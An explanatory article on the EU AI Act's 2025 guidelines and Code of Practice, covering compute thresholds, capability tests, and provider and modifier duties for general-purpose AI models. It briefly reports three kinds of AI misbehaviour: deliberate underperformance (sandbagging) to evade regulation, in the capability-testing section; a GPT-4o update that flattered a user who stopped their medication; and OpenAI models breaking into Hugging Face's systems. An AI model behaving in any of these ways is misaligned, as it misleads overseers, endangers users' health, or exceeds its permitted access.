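# How the EU AI Office Defined "General-Purpose AI Model" in Practice: The 2025 Guidelines and Code of Practice

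## What the AI Act says and why it needed two further documents

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that sorts job applications, but Chapter V concerns the models behind such products. It places duties on anyone who provides a "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, on the EU market. Familiar examples are the large language models used in ChatGPT and Gemini.

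The Act's definition of a GPAI model contains no figure that a developer could check. Two documents from July 2025 made it usable. On 10 July the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice, in which thirteen independent experts set out what a provider can do to meet its duties. On 18 July it issued guidelines on which models and providers it considers covered by the Act. Both documents have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, gained its enforcement powers. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

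### The definition, piece by piece

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model in one long sentence, available in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. Its two central, linked conditions are that the model "displays significant generality" and "is capable of competently performing a wide range of ...".

The other clauses matter less, but they also affect which models the definition covers. One mentions training with large amounts of data and "self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means that a model learns from raw data by predicting parts of it, such as the next word of a text, without labels from people. Because the clause begins with "including where", this kind of training is an example and not a requirement, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by training a model in some other way. The model must also be one that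 developers can build into a variety of "downstream" systems or applications, meaning those further along the chain from model to product. The definition applies regardless of how the model reaches the market, whether as a download or through an API, a connection that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's own servers.

Finally, the definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, which can include a free release.

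The exclusion is narrower than it looks when read with the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals explain the purpose of the articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties themselves. *Recital 97*, reproduced in full by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits the exclusion to models whose sole purpose is research, development or prototyping. A company that sells a product containing its own model has also placed the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the recital lifts the duties only if the internal processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Models in the Act's higher tier, "with systemic risk", should always carry their duties. It is therefore unclear whether a laboratory escapes the duties if it uses an unreleased model to write the code of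 a service it sells, since that use is internal but arguably essential to the service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that anything kept in-house is outside the Act's scope.

Recital 97 also separates models from systems. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, and the recital's example is a user interface. A chatbot app is a system in this sense, and the language model that composes its replies is the model. (The Act has a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for a system that someone builds on a GPAI model and that can itself serve many purposes. The Chapter V duties attach to the model.)

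Recital 98 comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. It says that models with "at least a billion of parameters" that have learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision should count as general and capable enough. Parameters are the numerical values inside a model that training adjusts. Recital 99 adds that large generative models are a "typical example" of a general-purpose AI model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video and so serve many different tasks.

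### What the wording leaves open

None of this settles a disputed case. The Act does not define how much generality is "significant" or list the tasks that count towards a "wide range". Recital 98 gives a figure of one billion parameters but, as the AI Office pointed out in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, does not specify what "a large amount of data" is. The recital also treats parameter count as one indicator among others, so the count alone does not determine whether a model with 900 million parameters qualifies.

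The gap is easiest to see in terms of computation. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which is similar to scientific notation and combines an integer with an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as a multiplication. Training consists of an enormous number of these operations. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats. Training compute is the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second, which is a speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about three years to reach 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand such chips would need a little over a day.

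Engineers commonly estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, a token being a word or part of one. A model with one billion parameters would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train on 20 billion tokens, and about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or 750 times as much, to train on 15 trillion. Both amounts of text are large by everyday standards, and recital 98 does not distinguish between the two resulting models, although the one trained on more text will probably be far more capable.

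The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a training compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, together with the type of output, to identify general-purpose AI models. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The AI Office also considered a list of qualifying tasks, which it judged infeasible because these models have too many uses, and benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, which it judged still too immature to support a legal classification. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

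The Commission set two different rules for counting training compute. To determine whether a model is a GPAI model at all, a provider counts the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the systemic-risk tier, the provider counts cumulative compute, including pre-training (the large first stage), later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). If a developer generates 100 samples, keeps the best ten and does not make the data public, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating the model, is excluded.

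### What depends on the answer

Chapter V imposes duties only on developers whose models meet the definition. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

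Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. Any GPAI provider that fails in its duties can be fined up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

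The duties are also broad. The duty to mitigate systemic risk, for example, does not specify what an engineering team should do. The Act therefore left two jobs unfinished, and the Commission gave them to different people. Its own staff wrote the guidelines on who has the duties, and outside experts wrote the Code on how those providers can meet them.

### Drafting the Code

Article 56 of the Act required codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law entered into force. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules instead, which gave providers a reason to cooperate.

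The AI Office opened the process with a consultation, which drew 427 submissions, and an online meeting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 people attended the meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups and draft the code. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. The chairs and vice-chairs explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the AI Office had selected them for expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests.

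The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024, when the Commission still expected a final text in May, according to its *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The second followed on 19 December. Participants sent in 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out on 11 March, because the chairs wanted more time to take in the feedback and make the text legally robust, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. In the week the May deadline passed, the AI Office told participants to expect both the Code and the guidelines "ahead of August 2025", LexisNexis reported in *EU AI Act* (2025). The final Code appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late. By then more than 1,000 stakeholders had contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose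 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Which of them had the most influence was openly disputed. On 30 April two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published a report arguing that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to weaken the Code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covered the report and a letter in which the US government's mission to the EU objected to the Code. In June the same groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies, alleging that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). On 30 June Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few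 leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

The chairs listed workshops for providers among the features of the process, but listed no equivalent for anyone else. The Act itself gives some basis for unequal access, since Article 56 lets the AI Office invite providers to participate in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". When the Code came out, a group of Members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act, made the more serious charge that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment. They wrote that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*,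 Andrews relays the allegation without confirming it. The same article reports that a trade body, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still found the text too prescriptive and broader in scope than the Act.

### Drafting the guidelines

The guidelines took less time to produce than the code and drew less attention. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on applying the law. The AI Office held a public consultation on the guidance for general-purpose AI models from 22 April to 22 May 2025, with a working paper that already contained a compute threshold. On 30 June the Commission presented a version to the Member States through the AI Board, which is made up of their representatives. It published the final text on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties for these models began to apply.

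The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), also provided scientific advice. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of outside experts to develop methods for deciding which models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risk. The JRC released six of the resulting studies on 14 October 2025, almost three months after the guidelines they had informed.

The Code was published in July 2025, eight days before the guidelines. Until the guidelines appeared, the only official account of which providers the Code concerned was a consultation paper, and the Commission then changed the threshold in that paper. The Code's chairs had already worked for months without a settled scope. They left questions of scope to the AI Office and wrote their third draft on the assumption that only a few models, from a few providers, would pose systemic risk.

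### The legal weight of each document

The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and a provider may dispute the European Commission's interpretation. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it says it will base enforcement on its own interpretation. A provider that departs from the guidelines therefore risks being fined before the Court decides who is right. The Commission also keeps some flexibility, since it has promised to assess each case individually and may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market change.

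The Code is voluntary and creates no duties beyond those in the Act, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. It gained legal effect only when the Commission and the AI Board assessed it as adequate on 1 August 2025. Since then, providers have been able to cite their adherence to demonstrate compliance, although the chairs' third draft stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is a stopgap until harmonised standards exist. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and they would give providers a legal presumption of conformity.

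The Commission has also said that it has no power to correct the Code, because outsiders wrote it. The Act requires providers to keep information on a model's energy consumption up to date, and a Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code seems to exempt them from this in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code adequate or inadequate as a whole. The European Ombudsman has opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to address the point. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) dates the inquiry to 19 February 2026.

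## Testing whether a model counts

To find out whether the duties in Chapter V apply, a developer starts with the European Commission's "indicative criterion". The Commission expects a model to be a GPAI model if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text, including computer code, or audio), images from text, or video from text. Because the criterion is only indicative, a model can meet it and still be too narrow to count, or miss it and still be general enough. The developer therefore also checks whether its model is an exception.

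### Estimating training compute

The Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips that did the training, usually graphics processing units (GPUs):

C = N·L·H·U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of GPUs, L is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak number of operations each one can perform per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached, which is below 100% because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the JRC, gives 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

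The architecture-based method starts from the model itself. For many language models it comes down to the rule of about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6·P·D

In the formula 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 combines the two parts of a training step. The forward pass, in which the model processes an example and makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. The Commission offers this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, Erben and colleagues count only the active ones. The formula also omits some extra computation that long texts require, but this rarely changes the result much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues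 obtained 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

The provider must judge its estimate to be accurate within 30% and document its assumptions. An operation counts the same at any numerical precision, so a provider cannot lower the total by computing with less precise numbers. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two, so the choice of method can change the estimate by more than the permitted error.

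Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts towards the 10^23 threshold, while the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk uses a broader cumulative total. If the developer merged several models or started from existing weights (the bulk of a model's parameters), the cumulative total includes the compute used to train them. The Commission excludes failed experiments and auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. It also excludes the parent model in distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. A small model can therefore gain abilities from one that took a great deal of compute to train, without that compute counting towards its own total.

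### The eight reference models

The Commission chose 10^23 by estimating the training compute of eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters. It did not name them.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B | Image | 1 billion | 200,000 GPU hours | 10^23 |
| C | Language | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
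| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | Language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | Language | 1 billion | 370,000 GPU hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

Models A and C show how far the test departs from recital 98, which gives a figure of one billion parameters. Model A has almost four times that many and was trained on trillions of tokens, yet it falls below the compute threshold. Model C has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text as Model A. If Model C's compute estimate were 30% too high, the true figure would be about 9 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. The Commission's annex on training compute contains no rule for an estimate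 whose error margin crosses the threshold.

Whether Model H passes the threshold depends on how its compute is estimated. The Commission describes it as a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the public description of a small model released in September 2024, lists the same number of hours on the same chips, so Model H is almost certainly this model. The Commission assumed a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gave 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest figure of the eight. But Meta also reports 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. With those numbers, 6·P·D gives at most 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the threshold.

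The two figures agree only if the chips ran at about 5% of their peak. They may have, or the reported hours may include work beyond the final training run. Llama 3.2 1B is an awkward reference model in any case, because Meta made it by pruning (cutting parts out of a larger model) and then training it to imitate the outputs of two larger ones. The threshold does not depend on Model H, because the other language models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23. Still, a developer with Meta's records could apply both of the Commission's methods and get opposite answers about whether the model meets the threshold.

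### Outputs and exceptions

Checking a model's outputs is usually quick. The Commission treats language as special because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers that no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It regards image and video generators as narrower, but includes those that work from a text prompt because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

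The Commission's main examples of models that fall outside the definition were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that only play chess or video games, or only simulate weather or other physical systems, do not meet the criterion because they generate neither language nor pictures from text. The Commission treats several other models as meeting the criterion but excludes them because they can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. These include models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, increase the resolution of images or fill in damaged parts of them. They also include a music generator, which meets the criterion only because it can sing lyrics, and lyrics count as speech.

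One of these examples fits the criterion badly. The Commission says that a model that sharpens images meets the criterion because it "can generate images", but such a model turns one picture into another and needs no text prompt. The Commission's reasoning matches an earlier draft, which covered all image generators. The model is out of scope either way, but a developer of a broader image-editing tool could not tell from the example whether the criterion applies.

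The guidelines give no example of a model that misses the criterion but still counts as general-purpose. For such a model, the Commission only refers back to the Act's definition, so a developer with a small but unusually capable model has little other guidance.

### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The April draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The AI Office based this threshold on four reference models. Two were language models with about one billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The other two became models A and B in the final list.

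The Commission explains the change in a footnote. It says that several of the original examples came from academic groups or research non-profits that trained them purely for research, so they did not represent the models that the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest and added six, all above 10^23. This correction is reasonable, because the Act concerns models on the market, but it also shows how much the threshold depends on the choice of examples, since the new set raised it tenfold. A model with one billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, would have met the draft criterion but falls well short of the final one.

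The output test changed as well. The draft covered models that can generate "text and/or images". That wording left out speech models, but the AI Office gave an example of one that should count anyway because benchmarks showed it could do as much as a text model. The final version added speech, which made the example unnecessary, as well as video, and it narrowed images to those generated from text. The legal form is also slightly looser. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, compute and output type created a presumption in the draft that a model was general-purpose, which a provider could rebut. In the final text, they are only an indication that it is.

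The draft guidelines gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might not count as general-purpose, because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop this example and add a footnote stating that text includes code. A provider can still argue that its coding model is too narrow to count, but it can no longer cite the Commission's example. The AI Office also relaxed the accuracy it expects. The draft had accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

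### Measuring abilities instead of compute

The Act defines a GPAI model by what it can do, so the obvious alternative is to test that directly. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, another of the JRC's external studies, worked out how. They started from a list of 14 cognitive abilities that draws on research into human intelligence, and picked four as most relevant:

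- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They recommend scoring models with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a battery of over 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to label how much each question demands of each ability. For example, a question may need little attention but a lot of reasoning. To measure reasoning, the evaluator groups the questions by how much reasoning they demand and excludes any that demand more of another ability. The model's score is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly. This avoids a weakness of ordinary benchmark averages, which mix easy tests with hard ones.

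Burden and colleagues then averaged each model's scores. They tried cut-offs from about 3 to 4.5, and the table applies three of these to some of their results.

| Model | Mean score | Passes at 3.0 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
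| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results differ sharply from those of the compute test. Llama 3.2 1B is well above the compute threshold by the Commission's hardware estimate, but the version Burden and colleagues tested, which Meta had tuned to follow instructions, fails at every cut-off. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, fails too. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above even the threshold for systemic risk, but with a cut-off of 4.0 it would not be a GPAI model, so its provider would have neither tier's duties.

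Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold to the authorities. They say that a mean of 4.0 seems to match what people intuitively regard as general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example, although its mean of 3.90 is just short. The type of average made little difference. The cut-off mattered more, as did the number of abilities that had to reach it if a regulator preferred a pass mark for each one.

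A test like this would also take more work. The scores mean little without a comparison to people, so Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale. For instance, about one person in 1,000 could solve a problem at level 3. Confirming level 5 directly would take around 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating instead. A provider might also have a reason to make its model do badly, known as sandbagging, because a low score would free it from the duties. A developer can estimate compute while planning the training, but it can run the test only once the model exists.

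### The dispute over compute

Industry groups had made much the same argument for capability tests. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, called the compute threshold "arbitrary" in its response to the draft guidelines. It argued that a figure needing constant revision would make it hard for companies, especially small ones, to plan. BSA wanted the Commission to consider whether a model's core capabilities could pose the significant risks that the Act addresses. The Commission's reason for keeping compute also concerns small companies. It argues that many developers have to work out whether they are covered, so the conditions must be simple to check. BSA's proposal also fits poorly with Article 3(63), which defines a GPAI model by its generality and competence. A model can be general without being dangerous, and the Act uses risk to separate the higher tier of GPAI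 models from the ordinary one.

Others in industry were more willing to accept compute as a measure. *Consultation Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general-purpose AI rules*, a response from the financial markets association AFME, objected to compute as the only test but accepted 10^22 as sufficient for now. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called capability evaluations the best measure in principle. But it preferred compute to the other simple measures, because the volume of training data reveals little about its quality and training spending is even more indirect. It asked for an optional capability-based route alongside the threshold.

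The Commission did not create a separate route, but the exception for narrow models partly serves as one, since a provider can use evidence about its model's abilities to show that the model should not count as general-purpose. The Commission also says it may consider benchmarks in future. According to the same submission, no standard method exists for measuring compute. The 30% margin helps with small discrepancies, but not with a tenfold gap like the one for Llama 3.2 1B.

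The think tank CERRE raises a more basic objection in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, warning that compute thresholds risk locking in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk. The Commission accepts that technological change may make its approach outdated, and defends compute only as the most suitable option "at present".

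Erben and colleagues are more sympathetic to compute. A developer can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and using less tends to make the model worse, so the measure is hard to game. But they recommend compute thresholds for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not for tracking a fixed level of ability, because training methods keep improving and developers need less compute each year to reach the same level. Their study mainly concerns the systemic-risk threshold, which they would raise to 10^26. The objection applies even more to the 10^23 threshold, which is meant to mark a level of ability. Distillation adds to the problem. In tests by Burden and colleagues, a distilled DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 2.85, clearly above GPT-3.5 Turbo.

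Mistakes at the 10^23 threshold matter less than mistakes at the higher systemic-risk threshold, because the ordinary duties are lighter and the exceptions allow for correction. The Commission has set no timetable for revising the 10^23 figure and promises to review it only when necessary. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the systemic-risk threshold twice a year.

It is unclear whether a revision should raise or lower the threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because models below it will become more capable. But the Commission based the threshold on the compute developers typically use to train a model with about one billion parameters, and that amount has been rising. The largest language model of that size in the April draft was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while two of the small models in the final list were trained on 36 trillion. If the Commission repeated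 its method with newer models, it could set a higher threshold even as models trained with less compute became more capable.

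## Deciding who answers for a model, and for which version

A developer whose model meets the definition still has to work out how many models it has and whether it is responsible for them. Developers usually release a model, train it further, make smaller copies and sell access to customers, who may change it again. The duties in Chapter V fall on the "provider" of a "model", so both terms need clear limits.

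### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission considers that a model's life begins when its "large pre-training run" starts. This is the main run on a large amount of data that gives the model its general abilities, and any smaller experimental runs before it do not count. Everything the same provider then does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of that same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because developers constantly derive models from one another, for example by distillation, merging weights or quantisation (storing the weights with less numerical precision), which makes it hard to say where one model ends.

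A provider keeps one set of technical documentation per model and updates it as the model changes. It can write a single copyright policy for all its models. A provider of a model with systemic risk also assesses risks continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The AI Office's draft of April 2025 would have counted more models in the same history. A second large pre-training run produced a "distinct model", and so did a large enough modification by the same company. The cut-off was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the systemic-risk duties, a third of the draft's threshold for each tier. Anything smaller was only a "model version". Each distinct model needed its own documentation, training summary and risk assessment. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the lower cut-off equals about 70 billion tokens of training,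 so a provider that trained such a model on that many more tokens would have had two models to document.

The final rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, so a provider can keep improving an old model in the meantime without losing the later date.

A model can change a lot within one lifecycle. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on research by the Future Society, a non-profit, covers 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. The analysts judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% figure is loose because it counts wider deployment as well as changes to the model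 itself. As a clear example of an update that went wrong, the article cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users and had told one of them it was proud of them for stopping their medication. The continuous duty to assess risks covers such updates in the systemic-risk tier, while providers in the ordinary tier only have to keep their documents up to date.

The rule is hardest to apply when a provider derives one model from another. Meta pruned Llama 3.2 1B from a larger model, then trained it further. That further training could be a late stage in the larger model's lifecycle or a separate large pre-training run, and the guidelines do not specify which.

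### Placing a model on the market

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and releases it, the European Commission regards the company as the provider. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the repository's host. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, although the Commission says this depends on the case.

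Making a model available to users in almost any way counts as placing it on the market, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service, a software library, or a copy on a customer's own servers. Building the model into a chatbot or mobile app also counts.

The most contested example is internal use. The Commission added it after the April draft, using recital 97's test of whether the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. That test fits poorly with the Act's articles. They define making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that uses a model only internally has not obviously supplied it to anyone.

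Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internally deployed models and systems under the Act. One objection is that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research argues that this exemption covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external, but accepts that some uncertainty remains for GPAI models. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Andrš notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only internally "had the broadest confirmed role".

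A model can also reach the EU inside someone else's product. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a software company in Canada, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market as soon as the app is on the market there, and the developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products intended for the EU. The software company then becomes the model's provider.

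The April draft had no opt-out and made the original developer the provider wherever it had supplied the model. The opt-out protects developers who want to stay out of the EU market, but it leaves the software company with duties it may be unable to perform, such as summarising training data it has never seen. The Commission does not reduce those duties for such a company.

### The one-third rule

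Recital 97 of the AI Act says that developers may modify or fine-tune GPAI models "into new models", but the Act does not say when a developer who does this becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

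The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. The rule of six operations per parameter per token shows the effect. If D is the number of original training tokens and d the number in the modification, the test is

6·P·d > ⅓ · 6·P·D

The number of parameters, P, cancels out, which leaves d > D/3. A modifier who continues training the whole of a dense language model therefore crosses the threshold only by using more than a third as many tokens as the original training did.

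Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A modifier would reach the one-third threshold, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, after training it on 5 trillion more tokens. Very few companies could afford this or find enough data. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens, which is enough to adapt the model to a profession's vocabulary and documents, takes 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the threshold.

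Some providers do not disclose how much compute they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold for the relevant tier, meaning a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary GPAI model or a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. The table applies each version of the rule to the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Further training tokens |
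|---|---|---|
| April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | about 70 billion |
| Final rule, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 0.7 trillion |
| Final rule, original compute known | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion |

The fallback is almost always stricter, because most GPAI models took more compute to train than the minimum for their tier. In this example, a modifier that builds on a poorly documented model faces a threshold about seven times lower, through no fault of its own. The lawyers' commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also criticises the underlying idea of a "significant change" as too unspecific.

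It can be unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, as many do, because the customer sends in data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests such a customer will often not be a modifier.

The final rule also left a gap. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and another company modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the second company does not meet the test because it added less than a third of the original compute. The AI Office's draft covered this case with a separate condition, because otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks. The final guidelines have no equivalent condition, though the Commission could still find the change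 significant or use its power to designate individual models as posing systemic risk.

### What a modifier has to do

For models without systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. This limit comes from Recital 109 of the Act. It is sensible because the original provider has already documented the rest, and the modifier may know little about it.

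Modifiers have heavier duties in the systemic-risk tier. If the original model was in that tier and the modifier passes the one-third test, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is in it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties of the tier. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. The April draft explicitly required the modifier to assess the whole modified model anew. The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines explains that modifiers need only document their own changes but doesn't mention this tier, so a company that read only the FAQ could underestimate its duties.

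### Measuring the change in behaviour

Compute shows how much work went into a modification, not how much the model changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another of the JRC's external studies, proposed measuring the change directly. They start from the four ability scores that Burden and colleagues used to decide whether a model is general-purpose. An evaluator scores the model before and after the modification and adds up the differences:

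d(C_o, C_a) = Σ |C_o,i − C_a,i|

Here C_o,i is the original model's score for ability i, and C_a,i is the altered model's. If a model gains half a level in reasoning and loses half a level in comprehension, its average stays the same, but the distance is 1. The paper favors this measure over others partly because, when several updates all push an ability in the same direction, the distances between successive versions add up to the distance between the first and the last. A regulator could therefore track gradual change.

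Their other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two models can have the same ability scores and still get different questions right. The measure, called CAPA, corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.71. A κ of 1 means they always give the same answer.

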